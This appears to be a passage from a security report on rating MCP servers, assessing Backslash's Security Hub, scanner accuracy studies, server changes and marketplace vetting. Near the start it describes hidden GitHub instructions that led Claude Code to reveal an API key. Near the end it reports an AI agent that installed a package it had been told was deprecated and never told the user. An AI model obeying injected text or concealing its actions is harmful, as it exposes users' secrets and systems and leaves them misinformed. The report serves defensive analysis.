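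Anthropic made a change of this kind to its coding assistant, Claude Code, in May 2026. The MITRE ATLAS entry on the case describes how Microsoft researchers hid instructions in content on GitHub and got the assistant to reveal an API key. Six days after Microsoft reported the problem, Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the system files that exposed the key, a fix that didn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

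Blocking data theft doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. An assistant can delete files without sending anything out, so the client also needs to restrict destructive commands. If poisoned documentation leads the assistant to recommend an outdated library, there may be no suspicious command to block, so someone has to check the code to catch the mistake.

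## The MCP Server Security Hub and how far a scan-based rating can be trusted

### What a user sees

Backslash opened the MCP Server Security Hub on 16 June 2025, nine days before it published the results of its scan. Users don't need to log in to search the Hub for a server by name or browse the most popular and the riskiest ones. Bismut wrote at the launch that the Hub held thousands of servers, and Backslash said in a press release later that month that it had more than 7,000, with new entries added every day.

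Each entry has a security score and details of the server's risks, such as malicious patterns, unauthorised network exposure or excessive permissions. It also gives the attack vector as "Local" or "Network" and shows whether the server comes from a verified GitHub publisher.

According to Bismut, the score depends on the server's vulnerabilities and their severity, its exposure to attack vectors, and its origin. The launch posts give no formula or weights, so users can't tell whether a seriously flawed server from a well-known company would score better or worse than a flawless one from an unknown developer. The details are more useful than the score because users can judge them against their own setup. For instance, someone who will run a server only over stdio can mostly ignore a warning about its network address.

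### Findings that the Hub left out

When the Hub launched, Backslash left out its findings about verified publishers' servers, which it was still disclosing privately. Naamnih and Ginzburg nevertheless encouraged anyone considering a server to look it up on the Hub first, "in order to ensure it is safe to use".

That advice didn't work for a verified publisher's server, because an entry without warnings could mean either that Backslash had found nothing or that it had found a flaw and was waiting for the publisher to fix it. Users are also likely to trust these servers most.

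Backslash could have told users about the gap without revealing any flaws by marking every verified publisher's server as "review pending". Marking only the flawed ones would show attackers which servers to examine. The launch posts mention no such label and give no date for adding the missing findings.

### The Hub as a way to find customers

The Hub also advertises Backslash's products. A 2026 partner page, GitNation's *MCP Server Security Hub*, tells developers to "start by vetting MCPs with our free MCP Server Security Hub". Backslash promoted the Hub from the start alongside a free assessment of a company's own servers, which requires registration.

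The commercial product followed in December 2025. According to Backslash Security, it finds the MCP servers on developers' computers, vets them, enforces an approved configuration and watches for changes. It also includes a proxy that inspects traffic to and from the servers and blocks suspected data leaks and prompt injection. In the announcement, the company calls vetting "essential" but "insufficient", because attackers can exploit a trusted server that has overly broad permissions. This position is more cautious than the one in June, and it could be right even though it also helps to sell the product.

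Backslash still listed the Hub among the free tools on its website in mid-2026 (Backslash Security, *AppSec Feed*), but the listing doesn't show how often Backslash rescans the servers. The Hub is no longer the only public rating. SiliconANGLE's *Manifold scores 7,700 MCP servers in Manifest expansion* (2026) describes a competing index whose scores combine the publisher's provenance with risks in the server's own declarations.

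### How often a warning is right

Backslash published no accuracy figures for its scanner, but other researchers have measured the accuracy of their own. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and searched it with 31 text patterns covering eight kinds of weakness. The scanner found examples of seven kinds, and Kraishan checked 42 warnings of each by hand.

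Of the 42 warnings about unauthenticated network exposure, 30 were right, but only 7 of the command injection warnings were. The address 0.0.0.0 in a server's code is fairly good evidence of an open server. A shell call, however, is dangerous only if outside input can reach it, and matching text patterns in the code can't show whether it does.

Kraishan used these results to correct the raw counts:

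corrected rate = share of servers flagged × share of warnings that were right

The scanner flagged 1,373 servers (9.57%) for network exposure, and multiplying by 30/42 corrects that rate to 6.8%. It flagged 152 servers (1.06%) for command injection, and multiplying by 7/42 corrects that rate to 0.18%, or about 25 servers. Across all the high-severity weaknesses, the correction cut the rate from 11.14% to about 7.6%.

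Other scanners do better on injection. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, used the code analysis program Semgrep and checked whether each flaw was in a tool that a model could call. They inspected 41 flagged servers by hand and found only four false alarms. Part of the difference may come from how the studies defined a false alarm. Li and Gao counted a flaw as real if a tool's input reached a dangerous operation unchecked, while Kraishan treated every undecidable case as a false alarm.

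The accuracy of Backslash's scanner could be close to either figure. About 12 of the roughly 70 servers in Infosecurity Magazine's account of the 2025 scan would be real cases at Kraishan's accuracy for command injection, and about 63 would be at Li and Gao's.

### How much a clean result is worth

Most Hub users want to know whether a server without warnings is safe, so a scanner's misses matter more to them than its false alarms. Kraishan inspected 120 files that the scanner had not flagged, found real problems in two, and describes this 1.7% miss rate as small.

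Kraishan scanned nearly 250,000 files, so if 1.7% of them contained a problem the scanner missed, there would be about 4,000 such files. The scanner raised only 4,719 warnings in total, many of them false, so it may have missed as many real problems as it found. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and Kraishan's margin of error runs from roughly 1,200 files to 15,000.

Results also depend on what the scanner reads. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that examined only the list of tools a server advertises. It flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so its warnings were useless for telling them apart. Backslash reads the source code, which should reveal much more, but even a perfect reading of Context7's code would not have shown what strangers had written in the documentation it delivered.

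A second scanner may catch some of what the first one misses, but the two may also disagree. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent. Of the 61,990 skills that all three scanners checked, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), another study of skills, found similarly little overlap and called a single scanner "a poor allow/block oracle". Skills aren't MCP servers, and the scanners were checking for different things, but anyone who compares the Hub with a competing index should still expect disagreements. A difference in score alone won't show which rating is right.

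### Why the published rates don't match

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers on the public internet instead of reading code. The headline result, that 91.8% lacked OAuth, looks far worse than anything in the other studies. OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The studies counted different things:

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
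|---|---|---|---|
| Naamnih and Ginzburg | Code of more than 7,000 servers that users run themselves | Servers explicitly bound to 0.0.0.0 | "Hundreds" |
| Li and Gao | Code from about 31,000 server listings | Servers with exploitable flaws in their tools, such as code injection | 833 |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | Servers bound to all interfaces, with authentication disabled, or open to requests from any website | 1,373 (9.57%) |
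| Padilla | 414 live, internet-facing servers | Servers without OAuth | 380 (91.8%) |

Kraishan's figure for network exposure seems to give only limited support to Backslash's. It does fall between 3% and 13%, the range that "hundreds" out of 7,000 could mean. But Kraishan's category includes two problems besides the one Backslash counted, and the paper doesn't report how many servers had only that one. Kraishan's servers also came from a registry whose earliest records date from September 2025, after Backslash's scan.

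Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers, about 2.7% of the roughly 31,000 listings their program could analyse for code flaws. Those listings came from four of the six registries in their study. Dividing by all 67,057 servers in the study gives 1.2%, but that total includes servers they didn't check for code flaws. The 2.7% is approximate because they added up the totals from the four registries, and a server listed in several of them may count more than once. Their data come from June and July 2025, close to the time of Backslash's research. They didn't count NeighborJack among the flaws, and the nearest comparison is with the "dozens" of servers Backslash found that allowed command execution.

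Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, some of which may still require a password, an access key or a fixed token. Padilla's own discussion wrongly calls them "unauthenticated". In one of Padilla's four rounds of measurement, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let callers use their tools with no credentials. That is still bad, but it is a quarter of the headline figure. The sample also leaves out servers that rejected the test requests outright, which probably removed some of the best protected ones.

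Padilla also excluded stdio servers, so the 91.8% figure doesn't apply to the locally run programs that Backslash studied. Live testing does show whether a deployed server requires credentials from callers, which a code scan can't show.

### When the server changes after the scan

A rating describes the code the scanner read, and the developer may have changed it since. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, their software packages or their network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent": the server kept the same identifiers while its description or destination changed. Of the servers that changed, at least half first did so on the day they were published.

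This doesn't mean that half of all ratings are out of date. The most common change was to the description, and correcting a spelling mistake there doesn't make a server less safe. But the registry doesn't record the tools in each version, so a developer can change what a tool does without affecting Kraishan's figures.

The 370 servers that kept their names but moved to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's AI application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

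Li and Gao describe one way a takeover could happen. GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days, but a directory may still link to that account's server. They found 212 listings that pointed to deleted accounts whose names anyone could register, and another 304 that pointed to the old names of renamed accounts. An attacker who registered one of these names could put a new server at the address the directory already linked to.

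A rating attached to the server's name would then describe the previous owner's code. A rating service can publish a fingerprint of the exact files it scanned, so that users can check whether they are installing the same ones. The Hub's launch posts don't mention fingerprints or version numbers.

### Whether popularity and publisher help

GitHub stars are a poor substitute for a scan, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's star count and its number of warnings. In a model that held code size, age and several other factors constant, the odds of a high-severity warning were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers usually have more code, which gives the scanner more to flag, so the advantage mostly disappears when a user compares star counts alone.

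The type of connection was more informative. The scanner gave high-severity warnings to 44% of servers that offered the old SSE transport, compared with 12% for Streamable HTTP. Kraishan suggests that SSE is a sign of older, less maintained code. Servers with silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity warning, though Kraishan did not adjust that comparison for code size.

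Kraishan did not test whether verified publishers write safer servers, so we can't tell from the study whether provenance belongs in the Hub's score. Knowing the publisher helps a user avoid impostors, but doesn't show whether the publisher still maintains the code.

### Does "look it up first" still work?

Most marketplaces leave the checking to the user. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders* reports that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server with no review, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an OX researcher made the broader claim that the company had found "no guardrails and no review" across the most popular marketplaces.

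The broader claim goes too far, since GitHub's registry did block the malicious server. OX's figures in that article come from 15,465 listed servers and mainly concern where their hostnames lead, which doesn't test vetting. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) even names a GitHub registry among the study's sources. Still, nine failures out of eleven is a dreadful result, and it makes an independent rating more valuable, because even an imperfect scan is better than none if a marketplace accepts anything.

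The advice works best for servers that users download, because they can install the same code that the scanner read. The OX researcher points out that the company behind a remote server can run different code from what it publishes. A rating based on the public code would not reflect the difference. OX also found six servers listed at expired web addresses that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from any AI application still set up to use the old server.

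The advice to "look it up first" also depends on a person choosing the server. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by the security company Glow on coding sessions in which an AI agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the deprecated server by name. Glow looked only at these sessions, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers.

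In one example, the agent chose an old Anthropic reference server for GitHub even though GitHub maintains its own. Anthropic is a reputable publisher, but it had archived the code and was no longer releasing security updates. Glow found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers. The worst was in a server that controls a web browser, where a successful prompt injection could run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix the flaw in the archived code. Nobody had yet seen an attack that used the flaws.

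An agent may look up a server and still ignore the result. In one session, the agent checked a package, was notified that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, concluded that "a lookup before install is not enough on its own".

The AI application could solve this part of the problem by refusing deprecated servers, even if the model selects one. A company could go further and allow only servers it has approved, a feature of Backslash's commercial product. Kraishan recommends that applications also record a server's host and the fingerprint of its package on first use, then warn the user if either changes. With those controls, the agent can't skip the check, and a developer can't replace the approved package without triggering a warning. Somebody still has to decide which servers to approve, and the Hub can help with that decision.
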